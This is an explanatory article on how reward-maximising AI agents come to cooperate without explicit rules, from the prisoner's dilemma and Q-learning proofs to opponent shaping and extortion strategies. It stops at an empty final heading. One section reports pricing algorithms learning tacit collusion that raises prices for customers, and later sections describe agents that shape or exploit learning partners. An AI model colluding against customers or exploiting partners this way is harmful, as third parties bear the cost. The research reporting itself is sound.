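# Cooperation among AI agents without symbolic rules, and the rationality it assumes

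## What does it mean for AI agents to cooperate without symbolic rules?

AI agents increasingly have to deal with other AI agents that serve different people and pursue different goals. Researchers in machine learning and game theory ask whether such agents can come to cooperate when each seeks only its own reward and no norm, contract or protocol requires them to. Any cooperation must then come from learning, as agents discover by trial and error that cooperating increases their own reward, or from inference, as they predict what the others will do. Nearly all of this research starts from one game, the prisoner's dilemma.

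### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025). Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the game, two players each choose simultaneously, with no binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives player A's payoff and then player B's.

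| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) use these same numbers in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. With them, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their version of the game in the same way in *CoopEval*, though each of their payoffs is 1 higher.

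If B cooperates, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting earns A one unit more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and by symmetry the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 0, though each would have preferred the 1 they would get if both cooperated. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so, are called social dilemmas.

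The outcome of such reasoning is usually described as a Nash equilibrium. A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Of the four outcomes in this game, only mutual defection is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing alone. From mutual cooperation, either player can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting. When only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting too. Choosing at random adds no other equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with probability p earns p less on average than one who always defects.

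The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither player needs a view of how the other thinks, so making them cleverer or better informed does not by itself lead them to cooperate in a single round.

### When the game repeats

When the game is repeated, a player can base its next move on its partner's last one. The outcome depends heavily on whether the players know when the game will end. If they know there will be exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100, as they would in a single-round game. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

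Theorists usually get around this by leaving the end open. After every round the game goes on with some probability γ (gamma). Mathematically, this amounts to saying that a payoff one round later counts for only γ times as much, and so γ also has the name "discount factor". A stream of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Three strategies for the repeated game appear throughout the literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two good payoffs (1 or 2) and switches if it earned one of the two bad ones (0 or −1). After the first round, each strategy's move depends only on the outcome of the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe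 each strategy completely, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

| | Start | Both cooperated | I cooperated, partner defected | I defected, partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

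When can grim trigger keep two self-interested players cooperating? If both use it, each gets 1 in every round, which is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

A player who defects instead gets 2 in that round. The partner then defects forever, and the player's best reply is to defect too, which yields 0 in every later round. Defecting is therefore worth 2 in total. Waiting to defect until a later round doesn't change the comparison, because the rest of the game looks the same from every round in which nobody has yet defected. Cooperation holds if 1/(1 − γ) is at least 2, which means that γ must be at least 1/2. Since 1/(1 − γ) is also the expected number of rounds, the players must expect at least two. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 2. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth only about 1.43, so defecting is better. John Nash had already described this strategy in comments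 on Flood and Dresher's experiment, where he pointed out that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold here. A player who defects against it once and then goes back to cooperating gets 2 and −1 over two rounds instead of 1 and 1. Defecting is better only if 2 − γ is more than 1 + γ, which again means γ must be below 1/2.

Pavlov does worse because it alternates between cooperating and defecting against a partner who always defects, so the partner collects 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Each pair of rounds is worth 2 to the defector and 1 + γ to a cooperator, so defecting is more profitable at every γ below 1. This is partly due to the payoffs chosen. If the temptation payoff is lowered from 2 to 1.5, Pavlov, too, sustains cooperation from γ = 1/2 upwards.

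These are special cases of the folk theorem: if γ is close enough to 1, almost any average payoff that the game allows, and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone, is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In some of these equilibria the players cooperate in every round, and in others they cooperate in only a third of them. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever γ is, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. There are infinitely many equilibria, some of them very bad, so proving that a cooperative one exists doesn't show which one a pair of learners will reach. Meulemans and colleagues call this problem equilibrium selection.

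### Learning a policy from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The agent learns a policy, which maps what it has observed to the probabilities of its actions. For an agent that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a policy is a row of the table above, except that the entries can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

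Training typically starts from a policy that chooses each move with roughly equal probability in every situation. The agent plays a batch of games and adds up the discounted reward from each. A training algorithm then makes moves that came before better-than-usual totals more likely and other moves less likely. This cycle repeats many times. No step is specific to cooperation, so if the agent ends up cooperating, it does so because cooperating went together with higher totals against the partners it met.

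When agents have longer memories or the game world is richer, a table can't list every situation, so a neural network replaces it. The network is a function that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output.

At first, "rational" will mean only that an agent maximises its own expected reward. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) had roughly this in mind in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* when they called trained agents an approximation to *homo economicus*, the self-interested chooser of economic theory. Stronger senses of the word, which involve what agents believe about one another's reasoning, are a separate matter.

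### Writing the rule down

The older approach to getting artificial agents to live together was to give them rules. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had mobile robots in mind, and cited a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred of them, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could not foresee every encounter between the robots, and having the robots negotiate each time two of them met might overwhelm them. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore argued that the designer should decide on social laws in advance, such as "keep to the right of the path", which every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey.

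Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws for robots on an n-by-n grid. Under the simplest law, all the robots move continuously along one winding loop that passes through every cell. They never collide, even if they cannot sense each other, but a robot may have to tour the entire grid, about n² steps, to reach a neighbouring cell. The second law, for robots that can detect others close by, adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. This lets robots plan much shorter routes. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that finding useful laws automatically is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

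All of this assumes that agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that following some laws might be irrational if each agent has a different designer. Keeping to the right is an easy case, because once the other robots do it, a robot that drives on the left only harms itself. But if a law requires cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, every programmer gains 1 by breaking it, whether or not the others keep it.

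Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how a written rule can sustain cooperation between selfish players. Each player submits a computer program that will choose its move, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining copy defects, and the deviator gets at most 0. So neither player can gain by changing its program, and the two cooperate even in a single round. Tennenholtz extended the proof to other games and obtained a counterpart of the folk theorem that doesn't require repeated play.

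The comparison is weak because it is purely textual. Adding a blank line to one of the programs makes both copies defect, even though the line doesn't change how the program runs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text, so that two programs that act alike are treated alike.

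### Three things the phrase can deny

Cooperating "without symbolic rules" may mean that no designer told the agents to cooperate or how to do it. It may also mean that an agent contains no explicit rule, such as a line of code or a sentence, that it consults when it chooses. Or it may mean that no outside mechanism enforces cooperation, such as a court or the contracts and mediators that Tewolde and colleagues test on language models.

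These do not always occur together in practice. A designer writes a social law into every robot's program. Each player chooses Tennenholtz's matching program for its own advantage, without a lawgiver, but the rule is still written in the program's text for anyone to read. The scheme also needs an outside machine to show each program the other's true source code and then run what the players submitted. Two grim-trigger players need no such machine, because the only punishment is the partner's later moves.

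In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer network on a six-round prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs above with 2 subtracted from each. The network's only input was the result of the last round, or a signal that the game had just begun, and its output was a probability of cooperating. Its training opponent was a search procedure that tried every sequence of moves against the current network and played the one that earned the opponent the most. The network was trained to increase its own return against that opponent. Averaged over ten training runs, the resulting policy was tit-for-tat.

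No designer supplied that rule, and nothing outside the game enforced it. It is harder to say whether the network contains an explicit rule. It has weights rather than a line that reads "copy your partner", but it has only five possible inputs, and listing the output for each gives tit-for-tat. For an agent this small, the weights are little more than an awkward way of writing the rule. So the result supports the claim that the designer gave the agents no rule, but not the claim that they contain none.

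*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) compares an untrained language model, whose prompt tells it to follow a strategy like tit-for-tat, with one that learned from reward to cooperate with cooperators and defect against a constant defector. The designer gives the first model its rule in plain words. An observer who saw only the moves could have trouble telling which model had received instructions.

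The network in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) starts out always defecting and settles on Pavlov, another named strategy. Other networks are harder to classify. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) used a dilemma with the payoffs above divided by three. Agents whose policy was a table of five probabilities learned tit-for-tat to two decimal places. Networks trained with the paper's improved algorithm cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation and 2% after mutual defection, but they also cooperated 45% of the time after their partner had exploited them, which tit-for-tat never does. These are averages over 20 runs, so single runs may be closer to a named strategy. This kind of inspection fails for networks that take in a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy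 calls such trained strategies "rather opaque", since one can measure how often they retaliate or forgive but can't easily work out what they will do at a given moment.

A designer can also encourage cooperation without supplying a rule. Aghajohari and colleagues trained their network against the searching opponent, but they also rewarded it for doing well against a copy of itself. They prove that in symmetric games this added reward amounts to training the two copies on the sum of their rewards. Without it, the network learned to defect in the first round and then copy its partner, so two such networks defect in every round when paired. Their tit-for-tat therefore depends partly on a training objective that already counted the partner's reward.

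## Do simple reward-maximising learners cooperate or defect?

Aghajohari and colleagues rewarded their network for doing well against a copy of itself. Most learners get no such reward. An independent, or naive, learner improves only its own reward and treats every other agent as part of a fixed environment. Pairs of independent learners usually end up defecting, but there are exceptions, one of which has been proved.

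### Why independent learners usually defect

Two independent learners with no memory learn to defect, because defecting earns each of them 1 more a round whatever the partner does. If both begin by choosing at random, each earns an average of 0.5 a round at the start and 0 at the end. Each adjustment is correct given what the partner is doing at the time, but earnings fall because both learners are adjusting.

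Memory should help, because a learner that sees the last round can find out whether its partner returns cooperation. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth. All their learners found the best way to play against tit-for-tat, but they had more trouble against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this to the partner's own adaptation, which kept changing the environment, and to the partner not starting with a policy designed to encourage cooperation. Learners with longer histories and longer periods of experimentation did best, though all had difficulty.

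The lack of a cooperative start matters a good deal. A new learner moves more or less at random whatever happened in the last round, so its partner gets nothing in return for cooperating and learns to defect. Once both defect, cooperating alone lowers a learner's payoff by 1 a round. A tit-for-tat player would have rewarded cooperation, but neither learner had an incentive to become one. The usual update also doesn't credit a learner for how its moves affect what its partner learns, which partner-aware methods try to do. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports the same drift towards defection in language models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

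In richer games, the outcome depends more on the environment. Leibo and colleagues studied sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while. Firing the beam earns no reward by itself. The agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more as apples became scarce. Agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, where cooperating requires close coordination, agents with larger networks cooperated more. So a more capable independent learner may be more or less cooperative, depending partly on which behaviour is harder to learn.

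### From always defecting to Pavlov

Quentin Bertrand, Juan Agustin Duque, Emilio Calvano and Gauthier Gidel proved in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can escape mutual defection. Their learners remember one round, so they face four possible situations: CC, CD, DC and DD, where a learner's own last move comes first. For each situation s and move a, a table holds a number Q(s, a). It estimates the discounted total reward from making that move now and the best-looking moves afterwards. After each round, the learner updates one entry:

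Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the two moves available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the latest evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. The learner plays the move with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by trying the other one.

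In the theorem the two players are in self-play, and they share a single table. Both start out defecting in every situation, and the last round was mutual defection. With no exploration, they are certain to reach Pavlov if the initial estimates meet three conditions:

- Q(DD, C) is above r_DD/(1 − γ).
- Q(DD, C) is below r_CC/(1 − γ) − (r_CC − r_DD)/(1 − γ²), while Q(CC, C) is above that same number and also above Q(DD, D).
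- Q(CC, C) is below r_CC/(1 − γ).

The payoffs in the paper's experiments depend on a number g between 1 and 2, the incentive to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2g, and mutual defection gives each 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 + g, and the cooperator gets g. At g = 1.8 these payoffs are 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8. The dilemma is mild at this value because defecting gains a player only 0.2 a round, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1.6 more than mutual defection.

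With γ = 0.6, defecting forever is worth 2/0.4 = 5 and cooperating forever is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9. The number in the middle condition is 9 − 1.6/0.64 = 6.5, which is also the value of alternating between 2 and 3.6, starting with 2. The last column below gives an illustrative set of starting values that fits.

| Estimate | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C), cooperate after mutual defection | between 5 and 6.5 | 6 |
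| Q(DD, D), defect after mutual defection | above Q(DD, C), below Q(CC, C) | 7 |
| Q(CC, C), cooperate after mutual cooperation | between 6.5 and 9 | 8 |
| Q(CC, D), defect after mutual cooperation | above Q(CC, C) | 8.5 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, which the paper also uses, both players defect in the first round and get 2 each. Q(DD, D) moves from 7 to 7 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.6 × 7 − 7) = 6.92. It keeps falling towards 5, the true value of defecting forever. After 17 rounds it is just below 6, and cooperating after mutual defection then has a higher estimated value than defecting.

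The players have switched to a policy called lose-shift, under which they cooperate after mutual defection and defect after any other outcome. They both cooperate in round 18. They both defect in round 19, because after mutual cooperation their estimate for defecting, Q(CC, D), is 8.5 and their estimate for cooperating is 8. They therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Q(DD, C) rises from 6 to 6.27 and then 6.50, because cooperating earns them a reward of 3.6. Q(CC, D) falls from 8.5 to 8.23 and then to 7.99, just below the estimate for cooperating, because defecting earns them only 2.

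From round 22 the players follow Pavlov and cooperate in every round. Q(CC, C) rises from 8 towards 9, so defecting after mutual cooperation never again has the higher value.

Each condition allows one part of this path. If Q(DD, C) starts below 5, Q(DD, D) never falls below it and the players defect forever. If Q(CC, C) starts below 6.5, Q(CC, D) stays above it and they alternate forever. If Q(CC, C) starts above 9, cooperating lowers it, so it may fall back below Q(CC, D).

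The theorem requires learners to start out what Bertrand and his co-authors call "optimistic enough". Against a partner who always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, while continuing to defect is worth 5. A learner that estimated these values accurately would never try cooperation, so a learner gets out of mutual defection only if it overestimates the value of cooperating.

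Bertrand and colleagues suggest obtaining such optimistic initial values from a period of purely random play. A random partner cooperates half the time, so in this example the learner comes to value defecting at 7.25 and cooperating at 7.05 in every situation. It therefore starts by always defecting, but its estimates come from a more cooperative setting than the one it now faces. These values violate the middle condition, since 7.05 is more than 6.5, but working through the updates by hand still leads to Pavlov in the tenth round. The conditions are therefore sufficient, but not all of them are necessary.

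Whether Pavlov is an equilibrium at all is a separate matter. Suppose a player defects once against a Pavlov partner after mutual cooperation, and then goes back to Pavlov. It gets r_DC, then r_DD while both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Had it cooperated, it would have had r_CC in both rounds. Defecting is therefore unprofitable only if

γ > (r_DC − r_CC)/(r_CC − r_DD).

With the paper's payoffs, the threshold is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, far below 0.6. With payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1, the threshold is (2 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 1, which is why Pavlov couldn't sustain cooperation there at any γ. The theorem assumes a γ above the threshold, so it doesn't cover that game.

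Exploration weakens the guarantee a little. If ε and α are small enough, the players reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Calling lose-shift cooperative is generous, because two lose-shift players defect every other round. In simulations with 100 runs for each combination of α and ε, cooperation was more likely at smaller values and disappeared at ε = 0.2.

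When Bertrand and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, a method called deep Q-learning, the learner reached the Pavlov strategy by a different route. They trained it first against a random player and then against itself, with exploration falling from 50% to 1%. Over five runs, it began to cooperate after being exploited, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation. It stopped cooperating after being exploited only at around iteration 6,000.

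### Learners with separate tables

The proof relies heavily on self-play, which Bertrand and colleagues name as their main limitation. In self-play, the players share a table, so they switch to cooperation in the same round. If they had separate tables with different numbers, one would usually switch first and get 1.8 instead of 3.6. The pair would then be in a situation that never occurs on the path above.

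Cooperation can survive this change. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two separate learners that used a close relative of Q-learning. Each learner received 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and either 1.5 or 1.25 for defecting against a cooperator. They first removed the randomness from learning, so that each update followed the average effect of the current policies. With low learning and exploration rates, the pair reached Pavlov from at most 40–50% of starting values. Restoring the randomness raised that share to 80–100%.

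Barfuss and Meylahn attribute this to chance fluctuations, which knock learners out of always defecting or grim trigger more easily than out of Pavlov. The process is slow, taking about a million rounds for learners that updated after every round and about a hundred thousand for learners that averaged their experience over batches of a few thousand rounds. The learners also gave future rewards a lot of weight, with γ set at 0.98 or 0.99.

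Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, turned the idea about fluctuations into a formula. Their two Q-learners have separate tables and never stop exploring, so they never settle permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore study how much of the time the learners cooperate. They compare how far the better move's estimate exceeds the worse one's in the most vulnerable situation. The smaller that gap, the more easily a run of unusual rounds reverses it.

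With almost no exploration, the gap when both players always defect is what a player loses by cooperating alone, r_DD − r_CD. When both play Pavlov, it is what a player loses by defecting once, γ(r_CC − r_DD) − (r_DC − r_CC). With the payoffs from the theorem, these gaps are 0.2 and 1.6γ − 0.2, so Pavlov is more stable than always defecting if γ is above 0.25. At γ = 0.6, Pavlov's gap is 0.76, nearly four times the gap for always defecting. With r_CC = 1, r_DD = 0, r_DC = 2 and r_CD = −1, the gaps are 1 and γ − 1. Pavlov's gap is then negative for any γ below 1, and γ would have to exceed 2 for Pavlov to be more stable.

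Meylahn and Schäfer checked their formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, each with ten starts and 200 million rounds. On a standard measure of classification, it scored about 0.95 out of 1 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would take up at least half. Near the boundary, the learners spend a fair amount of time taking turns exploiting each other, so learners that move away from mutual defection don't always cooperate steadily.

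Whether two simple learners cooperate depends on the payoffs and the learners' settings. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection for a pair of learners as the learning rate and discount factor vary. Published studies disagree about whether independent learners cooperate, and differences in payoffs and settings could explain much of the disagreement.

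### Larger groups

In a larger population, a learner may not meet the same opponent twice in a row. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 independent deep Q-learners on networks, where each played only against randomly chosen neighbours. An agent saw only its current opponent's last move. Each agent received a reward of 0.2 for mutual cooperation and −0.2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it received 0.3 and the cooperator received −0.3.

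Agents defected more in denser networks. When Son and colleagues linked each pair of agents with a fixed probability, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once that probability was above 0.2. In sparse networks built around a few well-connected hubs, where the average path between two agents was more than three links long, mutual defection stayed below 60%.

Son and colleagues explain this by the discount factor, γ. With these payoffs, an agent that keeps meeting retaliators does best by cooperating if γ is above 0.2. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy next time, so cooperating now brings it less future reward, much as if γ were lower. They also rewired networks without changing the average number of neighbours, and networks with shorter paths still had more defection. They suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short. That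 may be right, but rewiring also breaks up groups of agents who are all neighbours of one another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of path length.

Letting agents choose their partners increased cooperation, even when everyone could reach everyone. Telling agents who their opponent was did not help, and when they could see only one past move, it pushed mutual cooperation below 30%. A defector has to learn only how to exploit the one agent it picks, whereas a cooperator has to learn to retaliate separately against each of the many agents that pick it. When agents could see five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity and mutual cooperation recovered to over 50%.

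### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Cooperation can be best for both players and still be bad overall, because the payoff table leaves out other people it affects. Suppose the players are two shops, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other shop. If they cooperate, the shops gain and their customers, who aren't in the table, pay more. Economists call this collusion, and Bertrand and colleagues point out that economists worry about the same behaviour that machine-learning researchers try to produce.

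In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a standard model of repeated competition between a few firms. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They sustained the high prices through a learned pattern of punishment for a limited time, followed by a gradual return to cooperation. The result held when Calvano and colleagues varied the number of firms, gave them unequal costs or demand, and added several kinds of uncertainty.

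Some evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that uses machine learning spread after 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), whose study Bertrand and colleagues summarise, found that adopting the software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. If it only helped stations forecast demand, we would expect a lone adopter to gain too, so this pattern fits collusion better. But we can't tell from margins alone whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

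A more basic objection is that in most of the simulations the algorithms gradually stop exploring. According to Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024), whose arguments Meylahn and Schäfer review, this fading exploration is a key driver of the high prices, and the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. Algorithms that stop experimenting too early could keep charging high prices because they never found out that undercutting is profitable. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) lend this view some support, finding that learners with no memory can settle into partial cooperation even though they can't retaliate, since they don't know what happened in the last round.

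The theorem on Pavlov shows how an artefact of this kind could arise. Two players who share a table and never explore always make the same move, so the rewards for exploiting and being exploited never affect what they learn. With payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1 and suitably optimistic estimates, the same steps would lead to permanent cooperation, even though either player could gain by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues rule this out by requiring γ to be above Pavlov's threshold, but a simulation doesn't automatically meet that condition.

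High prices should last if learned punishment really deters price cuts, because a rival with better software would gain nothing by undercutting. If the algorithms are just stuck, better software would undercut them, and prices should fall as the technology improves. Meylahn and Schäfer's results count against the idea that fading exploration is the full explanation, because their learners never stop exploring and still move away from mutual defection when the payoffs favour it. They don't regard this as proof of collusion, since one would also have to show that firms have an incentive to use such algorithms and are likely to do so. The legal studies they cite suggest that collusion learned in this way is most likely legal under current antitrust law.

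## How can awareness of a partner's learning lead to cooperation?

Independent learners get no credit for influencing what their partners learn, for example by returning cooperation so that a partner cooperates more. Learning-aware agents train with an update that gives them this credit. Researchers call influencing a partner's learning "opponent shaping", even when the aim is cooperation.

### Anticipating the partner's next update

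Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known early method, LOLA. Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of the two players' policies, and V_A and V_B their expected discounted rewards. A naive learner follows the gradient ∇_A V_A, the direction in which changing θ_A raises V_A fastest while θ_B stays the same. LOLA instead tries to raise V_A as it will be after B's next update, on the assumption that B is a naive learner and will move θ_B by η∇_B V_B. For small steps, this gives

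change in θ_A = δ ∇_A V_A + δη (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A∇_B V_B,

where δ and η are the two players' step sizes. The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇_B V_A measures how A's reward changes when B's policy changes, and ∇_A∇_B V_B measures how a change in A's policy redirects B's learning.

A small example shows what the second term does. Suppose A cooperates with probability x after B has cooperated and never after B has defected, while B cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game without discounting, A cooperates in a fraction xq of the rounds. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so the average payoffs per round are

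A: 2q − xq = (2 − x)q

B: 2xq − q = (2x − 1)q.

A's naive gradient for x is −q, so a naive A gradually stops returning cooperation. B's gradient for q is 2x − 1, so B learns to cooperate if x is above 1/2 and to defect if it is below. LOLA takes B's learning into account, and its update for x is proportional to −q + 2η(2 − x). At x = q = 0.5 this update is positive whenever η is above 1/6, so if B learns fast enough, A learns to return cooperation purely for its own benefit. If A had no memory, B's gradient would be −1 whatever A did, so the second term of LOLA's update would be zero.

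Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs that were each 2 lower than those used here, so the figures below have 2 added back. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 a round, and pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02. LOLA policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. The payoffs are easier to interpret than these percentages, since the naive pairs earned almost nothing despite their 20.8%. In a separate test, a LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned 0.72 and its partner earned 0.46, both far more than naive learners earned when paired with each other.

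LOLA requires the partner's parameters, payoffs, learning method and step size. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the partner's policy from its moves. They tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where an agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the partner's beliefs about other players instead of the partner's parameters, with mixed results so far.

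LOLA's assumption that its partner is a naive learner is also wrong whenever both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives an example of a game in which LOLA can only settle on outcomes that are worse for both players, because each pushes ahead and expects the other to give way.

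### Extortion

In the small example, x also determines how the players divide the gains. At x = 1, A plays tit-for-tat and both earn q. At x = 0.8, A cooperates with probability 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is A's move. Against a partner who always cooperates, A earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and the partner earns 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Cooperating is still the partner's best reply, because it would get 0 from mutual defection. A strategy that makes cooperating the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains is called extortion.

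In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes an extortion strategy's factor χ (chi), which is at least 1, as the amount the player's own payoff rises for each unit the partner gains.

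In the example χ is 2, and B can't change it because A cooperates after 80% of B's cooperative moves, however B chooses them. A's rate of cooperation is therefore always 0.8 times B's. If B cooperates in half the rounds, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.3.

Meulemans and colleagues give the general formula, which for these payoffs becomes:

| Last round (own move first) | Probability of cooperating | χ = 2, φ = 0.2 | χ = 2, φ = 0.1 |
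|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 − φ(χ − 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CD | 1 − φ(2χ + 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| DC | φ(χ + 2) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number φ (phi) sets how strongly the player reacts to the partner's last move but doesn't affect how the two divide the gains. When χ = 1 and φ = 1/3, the strategy is tit-for-tat.

If B learns gradually, A's greed slows B's learning to cooperate. At x = 0.8, B's gradient towards cooperation is 0.6. At x = 0.55, A would earn 1.45 against a full cooperator, which would earn 0.1, but B's gradient would be only 0.1, so B would learn to cooperate about a sixth as fast. An agent that counts its rewards over all of B's learning therefore has some reason to be generous.

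### Learning as one long game

LOLA looks only one update ahead. Later methods, beginning with M-FOS (Lu and colleagues, 2022), treat a whole series of the partner's updates as a single long game. The partner updates its policy after each episode of several rounds. The learning-aware agent keeps the same network throughout and tries to maximise its total reward over all the episodes. For this agent, the partner's learning is part of how the environment works, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

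COALA-PG, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, is a policy gradient for this long game, meaning a formula for how to change the network's weights. It has to deal with one complication. Learners usually play several games in parallel and average over them before each update. Suppose there are N parallel games and that J is the agent's expected total reward, averaged over those games. Then

∇J = E[ Σ_b Σ_l ∇ log π(a | h) × (1/N) × (R_now + R_later) ].

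- E stands for the average over possible courses of play, and the sums run over every game b and every round l.
- π(a | h) is the probability that the agent's policy gave to the move it made, given the history h of that game, including earlier episodes. ∇ log π(a | h) is the change in the weights that makes this move more likely.
- R_now is the agent's reward in that same game from this round to the end of the current episode. Until the partner updates, a move in one game can't affect the others.
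- R_later is the agent's reward in all later episodes of all N games. The move contributes to the partner's next update, and the updated partner then plays in every game.

The formula sums the contributions of the N games, because each move accounts for only about 1/N of the partner's update and averaging would make its effect vanish as N grows. The factor 1/N also has to apply to R_now. Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS's published code omits it there, so with 16 parallel games the current episode gets 16 times the weight it should. In their experiments, M-FOS agents defected against naive learners from the start, while COALA-PG agents first encouraged cooperation and then exploited it towards the end.

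COALA-PG doesn't need the partner's parameters or learning rule, and it avoids the second derivatives that LOLA requires. But its training depends on repeatedly meeting freshly initialised learners, so that the agent can try a different way of influencing them each time. Real interactions rarely allow this. For example, a company negotiating with a particular rival can't erase what the rival has learned and try again.

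### Why extorters end up cooperating

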